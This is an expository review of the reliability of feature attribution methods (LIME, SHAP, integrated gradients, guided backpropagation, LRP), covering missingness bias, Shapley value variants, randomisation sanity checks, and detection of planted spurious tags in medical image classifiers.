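Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all hide parts of an input and run the model again. Suppose LIME divides a picture into 16 patches and blacks out each with a probability of one half. On average, only one query in 65,536 is the complete picture, and a typical query is half black. The training data may have contained no such pictures, so the explanation can rest on out-of-distribution inputs even when the original picture is ordinary. Integrated gradients also uses artificial inputs, but with a black baseline these are dimmed copies of the whole picture.

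To see what this can do to a score, suppose that patch $i$ adds $\beta_i$ to the log odds of "tumour", and that every black patch lowers the log odds by $c$ simply because the model has never seen black squares. With $z_i = 1$ for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one, the output is

$$f(z) = k + \sum_i \beta_i z_i - c\sum_i (1 - z_i) = k' + \sum_i (\beta_i + c)\, z_i,$$

where $k$ and $k'$ are constants. LIME reports $\beta_i + c$. If $c = 0.3$, an irrelevant patch gets 0.3, and a patch that counts slightly against a tumour, with $\beta_i = -0.1$, gets +0.2. The black squares have reversed its sign.

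*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows this kind of distortion, known as missingness bias, in brain scans. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a complete scan, but answered "healthy" when black patches covered other parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. The masks pushed predictions systematically towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. The evidence for bias is this systematic shift, since a single changed prediction could mean that the model makes legitimate use of the surrounding tissue.

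People can also deliberately build a model that responds differently to masked inputs, so that masking-based methods miss the model's use of attributes such as race or gender.

### Measuring the bias and correcting it

To measure missingness bias, Sridhar and colleagues count how often the model predicts each class, first on complete inputs and then on inputs with randomly masked features. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of class $c$ in the two sets of predictions, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

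$$D = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

For example, if a model labels 50% of complete scans as healthy but 80% of masked ones, $D = 0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$.

The measure is easy to compute but imperfect. A model that guessed randomly in the right proportions on masked scans would have a bias of zero. Some shift is also reasonable. If 60% of scans are healthy and the mask hides everything, the best guess is always "healthy", which gives a bias of 0.51.

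The researchers' correction, MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. It replaces the list of logits $z$ for a masked input with

$$Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a square matrix and $b$ is a list of offsets. Training chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's own prediction for the complete input, which requires no true labels. The brain scans have four classes, so MCal has only $4^2 + 4 = 20$ numbers to learn. The training loss is convex, which means that the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

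They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, with a vision transformer for images, Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, for tables. They masked images with black patches, text with a dummy word and table columns with their averages. The figures are the bias averaged over masking rates:

| Data | Uncorrected | Model retrained on masked inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
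| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest radiographs | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| Patient records (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

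MCal did this without reducing accuracy on complete inputs. Other simple remedies were unreliable. Filling patches with the average colour instead of black reduced the bias on chest radiographs but increased it on brain scans and tissue slides. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

The comparison with retraining favours MCal because the table uses a separate MCal correction for each masking rate but a single retrained model for all rates. With a single correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

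The evidence that MCal improves attributions is weaker than the evidence that it reduces the bias. On the brain scans, keeping only the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the original output better with MCal. But this test also uses masked images, and MCal learns to make masked images produce the original answer. The result might therefore have improved even with a random ranking of patches, which would be a useful control. LIME also gave less weight to the borders of the scans, where tumours are less likely to be. This makes the maps more plausible but doesn't necessarily make them more faithful to the model's reasoning.

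There is also an algebraic limit. SHAP subtracts the output for one masked input from the output for another, so a constant offset $b$ cancels out if SHAP is explaining the logits. The corrected scores for patch $i$ are then just mixtures of its old ones, $\tilde a_{i,c} = \sum_k W_{ck}\, a_{i,k}$, where $k$ runs over the classes. In the toy model above, no constant offset would remove the spurious $c$ from each patch. An offset that grew with the number of hidden patches would, and separate corrections for each masking rate can provide one. (SHAP scores for probabilities are different, because there even a constant offset changes the differences.)

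*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead tries to discount strange inputs by multiplying the model's output for each masked image by an estimate of how familiar that image is. This stops a confident output on a strange image from dominating the map, but it can confuse familiarity with importance. Suppose that hiding a patch leaves the output at 0.9 but makes the image look odd, with a familiarity of 0.6. The adjusted output is 0.54, so a plain occlusion test would report a drop of 0.36 for a patch that did not affect the model's output.

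### Using only real data

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) proposes avoiding artificial inputs. It defines an attribution as valid only if it comes from an unmodified dataset that represents the conditions in which the model operates. LIME fails this definition because it generates artificial neighbours for the input, and the usual versions of SHAP fail it because they mix values from different examples.

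Their own method, DFAX, runs the model on a real dataset and sorts the examples by predicted class. If the model assigns the input to class $y$, the score of feature $j$ is

$$a_j = p(x_j \mid \text{prediction is } y) - p(x_j \mid \text{prediction is another class}),$$

where each $p$ is a smoothed estimate of how common the value $x_j$ is in that group. For a film review that the classifier calls positive, DFAX picked out "compelling", while a rival method picked "real".

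Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets by replacing the highest-scoring features with random values and tracking the predicted probability of the original class. A lower average probability means a better ranking. DFAX averaged 0.32, compared with 0.46 for the best existing method tested and 0.57 for a random ranking. The random replacements create unrealistic inputs, which Li and Ting allow because they play no part in building the explanation. The evidence for a method based on real data therefore comes from artificial data.

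More fundamentally, DFAX is an unreliable guide to which features a model uses, because it needs only the model's predictions. Two models that make the same predictions on the dataset get identical attributions, even if they use different features. A feature the model ignores gets credit if its values differ between the predicted classes, while a suppressor variable the model does use gets none if its values have the same distribution in every class. DFAX may still be useful for showing which values are typical of a predicted class.

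### Two kinds of Shapley value

The weighbridge table had two rows for SHAP because there are two common ways to fill in missing features. If $\bar S$ is the set of features missing from $S$, they define the value of $S$ as

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version takes the missing values from other examples, regardless of the present features' values. The conditional version averages only over cases that agree with the present features, so it preserves the correlations between features. The two versions are the same if all features are independent.

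In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) describe how marginal filling, applied to a model that looks for malicious Windows programs, might combine the header of one program with the imported functions of another, producing a file that no compiler would write. They prove that these mixtures differ in distribution from real files whenever the groups of features depend on each other. This doesn't always make the attribution misleading. In a linear model, the marginal score is still the feature's weight times its difference from the average. But attributions can mislead when the model has interactions between features, because its outputs for impossible files are largely accidental.

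Conditional filling avoids impossible files but can credit a feature that the model never reads. Suppose that a detector outputs 1 if a program is compressed ($B = 1$) and 0 otherwise, and ignores whether the program has an oddly named section ($R$). Half of all programs have each property. Mohseni and colleagues show that the conditional score of the unread feature is

$$a_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

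The formula follows from the two orders in which the features can arrive. If $R$ comes after $B$, it adds nothing, because the output is already known. If it comes first, it changes the expected output by giving a clue about $B$. For a program with both properties, the scores are:

| Type of Shapley value | How often $B$ and $R$ agree in the data | Compressed ($B$) | Odd section name ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
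| Marginal | any share | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 80% | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Conditional | 20% | 0.65 | −0.15 |

In the middle row, $\mathbb{E}[f \mid R = 1] = 0.8$, so $a_R = (0.8 - 0.5)/2 = 0.15$. In the last row, the detector is the same, but the feature's attribution has the opposite sign because the data has changed.

The sign can also differ between the two versions on the same data. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $f = 100x + y$ and a dataset in which the pairs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally common. For the input $(1,1)$, the marginal score of $y$ works out at $1 - 2/3 \approx +0.33$. The conditional score is

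$$\tfrac{1}{2}(51 - 67.33) + \tfrac{1}{2}(101 - 100.5) \approx -7.9.$$

The average output is 67.33, but it is only 51 among cases with $y = 1$, because $x$ is often 0 in those cases. The negative score reflects this association between $y$ and $x$, even though raising $y$ always raises the output.

This also happens in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten measurements. The conditional method still gave non-zero scores to the other seven, partly because of correlation and partly because it looked for patients with exactly the same values. If every value in a patient's record is unique, learning any one of them identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same score. Averaging over similar patients reduces this problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

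When several columns carry identical information, conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between them. Mohseni and colleagues tested this by adding exact copies of 20 features to a malware dataset. In one tree-based detector, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the predicted half, while accuracy stayed the same. Some of the credit that moved to the copies may be faithful, because the detector may use them. A tree can split on a new column only if it was trained with that column, and in explaining their results, they describe trees splitting on one copy or another. They nonetheless present the drop as a fault of SHAP alone, with the detector held fixed.

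Chen and colleagues consider marginal values useful for debugging, because they show what the model computes. They note that conditional values can show whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it. If a surprising feature was scored conditionally, its marginal score is worth computing too. If the marginal score is zero for every input, the feature's credit comes from correlations in the data. A non-zero marginal score, computed exactly, means that the model uses the feature.

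### Recomputing an unexpected sign

A practical test for an unexpected sign is to recompute the attribution with several baselines and several ways of filling in missing features, giving a reason for each. These are best chosen before seeing the scores, because otherwise it is easy to keep whichever baseline gives the expected sign. For SHAP, the choices include the background dataset from which it draws missing values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this dataset changes the quantity SHAP estimates. For example, SHAP compares an older man's risk of death with that of his peers if the background is older men, and with everyone's if it is the whole population.

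If an attribution's sign changes with the baseline, the question was underspecified, and neither sign should count as evidence about the model until someone justifies one of the baselines. A change between black, grey and blurred patches is more suspicious when all three are meant to represent a feature's absence. In that case, the next step is to mask regions that shouldn't matter and check whether the predictions drift towards one class. A sign that stays the same under every reasonable baseline is less likely to come from the baseline, but all the masked images may still be unfamiliar to the model in the same way.

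Sarpong and Commey want studies to report these choices along with the map. In the loan example, suppose the lender has to tell a refused applicant what set them apart from approved applicants, who had missed one payment on average. The baseline is then one missed payment, and the applicant's three missed payments get a score of −2.

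## Maps that stay the same when the model's weights are randomised

A randomisation test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution with the same method, which should change a faithful map. This differs from recomputing the attribution with another baseline, which changes the method's settings but not the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested guided backpropagation, a method popular for its crisp maps, on a network that estimates children's ages from bone radiographs. The trained network's map was virtually indistinguishable from the one they got after randomising every weight.

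### Randomising from the top down

The main experiments used the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues first randomised the top layer, which outputs the class scores, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the layer nearest the image, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

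They compared maps using the similarity index from the planted-background experiment (SSIM), a measure of edge directions, and the rank correlation between pixel scores, computed once with the scores' signs kept and once with absolute values. Unrelated random maps score close to zero on all of these.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed at any step, and neither did guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug, which had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed. The bone-age comparison may have the same fault, since it randomised those layers too. But in Sixt and colleagues' own run, the guided backpropagation map still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16,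 even though that layer determines the answer.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16 with more methods. Randomising the upper layers barely changed the maps from six of them: guided backpropagation, its predecessor Deconvnet, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All six pass scores backwards through the network by modified rules instead of using the true gradient. In the user study, participants firmly rejected a classifier with a randomised top layer because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its maps.

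Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result, which a picture of four pixels can explain:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

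Both gradient-times-input maps highlight only pixels 3 and 4, because the input is zero everywhere else, and pixel 3 is stronger in both. The random network's scores are somewhat smaller and have the opposite signs. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird stayed visible, and the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high for absolute values. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which integrated gradients failed the test on unsigned maps but passed it on signed ones. For these methods, much of the visible shape comes from the input image, and dropping the signs hides much of what the weights contribute.

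### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, y)$ for an input $y$. Let $R$ be the gradient arriving at such a unit from above. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ was positive and passes on zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation also discards negative values of $R$:

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbf{1}[y > 0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[y > 0]\,\max(0, R)$$

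This looks like a small clean-up, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that it can remove the class from the explanation. They analysed a simple convolutional network with random weights. It compares each small patch $y_j$ of the image with many filters $w_i$, and a weight $V_{ij}$ connects each result to the class score. Up to scale, patch $j$ contributes

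$$\sum_i h(V_{ij})\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$$

to the map, where $h(V) = V$ for the gradient and $h(V) = \max(0, V)$ for guided backpropagation. With the gradient, positive and negative weights cancel on average and leave noise. With guided backpropagation nothing cancels, so the sum is roughly an average of the filters that respond to the patch. Such filters point, on average, in the direction of the patch itself:

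$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights, and the class no longer appears in the formula. Each piece of the map is therefore a rescaled copy of the corresponding piece of the image, and together the copies approximately rebuild the image.

Nie and colleagues obtained maps showing a recognisable cat from a three-layer network and a VGG-16, both with random weights. The networks' small filters are essential, since a random network that connected every pixel to each of 4,096 hidden units produced only noise.

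During training, early filters learn to respond to edges, so flat areas drop out of the map and an outline remains. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but randomised the layers above them, the map looked almost the same as with the fully trained network. When they slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", the gradient map changed drastically, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

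Readers also expect a good classifier to use the animal's outline. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no model, produces very similar pictures. Sixt and colleagues add that standard test images usually contain a single object, so people don't notice that the map would be the same for another class.

### Why related methods lose the upper layers

Deep Taylor decomposition and one common form of LRP lose this information in a different way. They start with the class score and share it out among the units of each layer in turn, counting only positive contributions. A unit $j$ with output $h_j$ receives

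$$r_j = \sum_i \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij} h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{ik} h_k)}\; r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the score of unit $i$ in the layer above and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. Each layer thus multiplies the list of scores by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting list $v$,

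$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top} v),$$

which is a multiple of the same map $c$. The upper layers can then change only the map's overall scale or sign.

A toy network with two units per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that each unit passes two-thirds of its score to the unit directly below and one-third to the other:

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat", (1, 0) | Starting from "dog", (0, 1) |
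|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) |

After four layers, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. Negative matrix entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ keeps the two lists at right angles however many times it is applied.

To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started with pairs of random score lists at the top layer and tracked the angle between them as the scores were passed down through the network. For nearly all the modified rules, the lists became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores influence each other. DeepLIFT also converged when the researchers removed that interaction, which is good evidence that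 the lack of interaction causes the convergence. In another experiment, they left the network intact and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

The convergence theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because discarding negative gradients is not a matrix multiplication. Nie and colleagues explain why guided backpropagation's maps stay the same when the weights are randomised.

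### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounds the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. A good method would then give similar maps for both.

They designed tasks that avoid this. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for networks with random weights, so it passed the randomisation test.

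This shows that guided backpropagation is sensitive to some of the weights, but it doesn't contradict the finding about upper layers. In the digit tasks, the trained and random networks differed in every layer, including the early ones that guided backpropagation uses. A better check would be to randomise only the upper layers on the same tasks.

Binder and colleagues object to the way the test compares maps. One factor of the SSIM between maps $A$ and $B$ is

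$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore favours noisy methods, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. Its scores are a poor way to rank methods.

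They also point out that randomising from the top leaves part of the model in place. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part and $g$ the upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank before and after $g$ changes. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, their LRP maps kept the outline of a fish and still ignored the lake and grass. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, preserve even more. After a single layer of ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores were still strongly related to the old ones.

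When they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output substantially better than gradients or integrated gradients did. This is their most awkward result for critics of guided backpropagation. However, blurring an object's edges probably harms most classifiers, so a plain edge detector might also do well and would be a useful control. The result also depends on the type of intervention. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels and then retrained the network. In that experiment, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than a random ranking.

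These objections don't defend a method that has converged, because the algebra doesn't depend on a similarity index or a choice of task. If randomising the upper layers changes the output but not the map, the map cannot explain what those layers contributed. The highlighted region may still matter, because the edges it contains may belong to a relevant object. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, or that it is noisy. Grad-CAM passes, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it can give positive scores to pixels that cannot affect the output.

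### Word and position preferences in text

Methods for text can have their own biases, such as favouring punctuation or the first word. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases by training language models on a task with nothing to learn. Each example was a sequence of 20 tokens, such as commas and full stops in random order, with a random label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each with different random seeds, and recorded which token each of six methods scored highest in 1,000 test sequences. A method with no bias towards any position should score each position highest equally often.

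A skewed result could come from one training run, the type of model or the attribution method. Kamp and colleagues separate these with three comparisons, all using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They compare seeds to measure how much the preference varies between training runs. To measure the combined preference of model and method, they pool the seeds and compare the result with a uniform distribution. They then compare methods on the same trained models to see how much comes from the method, because a preference that came only from the model should appear with every method.

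The position results for commas and full stops were:

| Method | Distance from uniform, BERT | ModernBERT | Average distance from other methods, BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
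| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

For scale, a method that always chose the first of 20 tokens would be about 0.92 from uniform. The gradient had by far the strongest position preference, and on ModernBERT it favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients had a much weaker position preference but favoured full stops over commas. Across the three artificial datasets, ModernBERT tended to show weaker position preferences and stronger word preferences than BERT.

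Kamp and colleagues suggest that an outlying method is more likely to be biased. The method furthest from the others was also the furthest from uniform in all six comparisons of position and in four of the six comparisons of words. But LIME on ModernBERT was the closest to uniform and still the second furthest from the other methods, because they shared a preference that it lacked.

A uniform distribution may also be the wrong standard for faithfulness. A model that has learned nothing useful still computes an output, and that output may respond more to the first token than to the tenth. In that case, a larger gradient for the first token would be accurate. All ten runs start from the same pretrained model, so an attribution pattern that persists across seeds could come from pretraining.

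An intervention test could help, but the two standard ones failed here. One removes the highest-scoring token, the other removes everything else, and both average the change in the probability of the correct label. Every method scored close to zero. The two labels were random and equally common, and any change that raises one label's probability lowers the other's, so the changes cancel out whichever tokens the method chooses. The average absolute change would be more informative.

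The researchers also trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect in real sentences, and both had F1 scores above 0.98. Each test text joined three sentences of the same class, and the test set included all six orders, so a method that followed the content should have favoured each position equally often. BERT's attributions leaned towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. On ModernBERT, for texts with causal statements, SHAP's attributions were 0.11 from uniform and LIME's only 0.01. The models and texts were the same, so that difference must come from the methods. Reordering the text is also an easy way to check a single odd attribution. If the highlight stays at the end whichever sentence is there, the attribution depends more on position than on content, though the cause could still be the model rather than the method.

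### Stability under small changes

The comparison between seeds is one way to measure stability. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a more general index. They apply many small changes $\tau$ to an input or model, measure the average distance $d$ between the old attribution $E(x)$ and the new one, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

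$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}, \qquad \Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[d\big(E(x), E(\tau(x))\big)\big]$$

Different versions of the index cover noise in the input, duplicated features, retraining, shifts in the data and consecutive moments in a time series. The researchers found widespread instability in popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information were more stable, but they describe the whole dataset and don't explain individual predictions.

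An unstable attribution can be a correct description of an unstable model. For example, when the input to $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ moves from $(1.00, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1.00)$, the output stays at 1.01, but the gradient changes from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ because the model has switched from one feature to the other. The distance between the gradients is $\sqrt{2}$, which gives an index of 0.41. A method that always returned $(0.5, 0.5)$ would have a perfect index of 1 but would not show the switch.

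Retraining raises the same problem. A retrained model can make nearly the same predictions as the original from different features, and faithful attributions for the two models should then differ. Sengupta and colleagues accept that stability complements faithfulness but cannot replace it.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomised a network from the top down and tracked two scores. Infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input, rose sharply from the second or third layer onwards. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much the attribution moves when the input changes slightly, stayed almost the same, so this measure of stability gave almost no sign that the network had lost what it had learned.

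### Agreement between related methods

Several methods can highlight the same odd region without providing independent evidence. Deep Taylor decomposition, the common form of LRP and excitation backpropagation all use the rule that counts only positive contributions, so they can agree because they share its defect. Another version of LRP gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input in many ReLU networks, so a match between the two in those networks provides no new evidence.

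Agreement between methods that work differently, such as a gradient and an occlusion test, is stronger evidence than agreement between similar methods, although masking has its own problems. Taking a majority vote among methods is still risky. Of the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues analysed, only DeepLIFT remained sensitive to the upper layers, so a vote could have rejected it as the outlier.

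## Hospital tags on radiographs: false alarms and missed faults

An attribution map can depend on the model's weights and still not help anyone find a fault. Suppose an engineer receives a network that grades knee arthritis from radiographs, and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag printed on the images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps would reveal such a fault. They also tested for false alarms, in which a map points to a shortcut that the model does not use.

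### Planting the tag and checking that it worked

For both tests, the researchers had to know, without looking at a map, whether a model used the tag. In the main experiment, networks sorted children's hand radiographs into five stages of bone development. The researchers added the letters "MGH" to training radiographs in the pre-puberty class, so that the tag predicted the label. They trained other networks on radiographs with a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background instead. They repeated the experiments with knee radiographs and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

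To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score. Let $x$ be a picture without the tag, $x^+$ the same picture with the tag added, $c(x)$ the class that the network predicts, and $j$ the class that carried the tag in training:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(c(x^+) = j \;\big|\; c(x) \neq j\big)$$

For example, if a network assigns 200 untagged radiographs to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag makes it classify 180 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the planted signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

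The score is an intervention test repeated over many pictures, but it counts only changes of class. The two thresholds exclude everything between them, probably including many real shortcuts. In the COVID-19 detectors, for instance, swapping a side marker changed the log odds a great deal without reversing the diagnosis.

### Known tags, unknown tags and false alarms

The researchers then compared maps from four methods using SSIM, the index of visual similarity from their earlier experiments. They made four comparisons:

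| Comparison | Maps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model on a tagged picture, and an ideal map with all its weight on the tag | High |
| Unknown signal | Spurious and normal models, both on an untagged picture | Low |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious models, both on a tagged picture | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model on a tagged picture, and the ideal map for the spurious model | Low |

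The unknown-signal comparison imitates the engineer's position. If the pictures to hand have no tags, the maps can give a warning only by looking different from those of a sound model. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat an SSIM of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for bone age were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
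|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it and the picture contained it. Results for the stripes were similar. The maps mostly missed the blur, even in pictures that contained it. A blurred background has few edges and no distinct object to highlight, and a map shows where the model responds but not which property of that area it responds to. The blur result is less certain than the tag result because another table in the paper's appendix gives a similar-looking measure for blur under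 a different name, with values from 0.49 to 0.92.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the tag is unknown and absent. This is clearly right for guided backpropagation. The spurious and normal models had nearly the same maps (0.75 similarity), as one would expect from a method that largely redraws the picture's edges. For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35–0.39, which is "weak" on the paper's own scale, so the two models' maps looked rather different. The researchers don't report the similarity between two normal models trained from different random seeds, though they could have calculated it because they trained five models for each condition. If it is also about 0.37, the difference is ordinary variation between training runs.

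Even if the difference is real, the engineer has only one model and nothing to compare it with. The researchers therefore advise using maps to confirm a suspicion, by choosing pictures that contain the suspected signal and explaining the score of the class that the signal is thought to favour.

Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a known tag, with a score of 0.81. But it also had the highest false-alarm scores, which suggests it highlights crisp lettering whether or not the model uses it.

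### How false are the false alarms?

A map helps confirm a suspicion only if it looks different when the suspicion is wrong. For bone age, the maps of spurious models were closer to the ideal tag map than those of normal models, but only by 0.09 for the gradient and 0.21 for integrated gradients. For dog breeds, gradient maps from normal models scored higher against the ideal map (0.76) than those from spurious models (0.71), so a bright tag on a dog's gradient map was hardly evidence that the model relied on the tag.

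The attribution method can cause this. The researchers used integrated gradients with an all-black baseline, so black pixels score zero. In the black corner of a radiograph, only a white tag can get a nonzero score, so even a small gradient will make it stand out.

But some of these alarms may be faithful. Suppose a network's raw score for pre-puberty is 1.0 and its score for the winning class is 4.0. Adding the tag raises the pre-puberty score to 2.5. The prediction doesn't change, so this picture adds nothing to the spurious score, yet a faithful map of the pre-puberty score should attribute 1.5 to the tag. A network with a spurious score below 0.1 might respond like this to most pictures. The researchers could have separated faithful alarms from false ones by reporting how much the tag changed the raw scores of their normal models.

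### The limits of image similarity

SSIM is also a poor measure of whether a map highlights the tag. It compares two images in small windows and averages the scores, and a window that is blank in both images scores a perfect 1. If the tag touches only 4% of the windows, a blank map will score about 0.96 against the ideal map, well above guided backpropagation's 0.81.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a related problem when they applied the same measures to simulated maps of simple shapes. An ideal map scored 1.000 for a known signal, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. Noise scored 0.996 in the unknown-signal and false-alarm comparisons. Yet Adebayo and colleagues report an SSIM below 0.00023 between two pictures of random noise, which is why they consider 0.3 meaningful.

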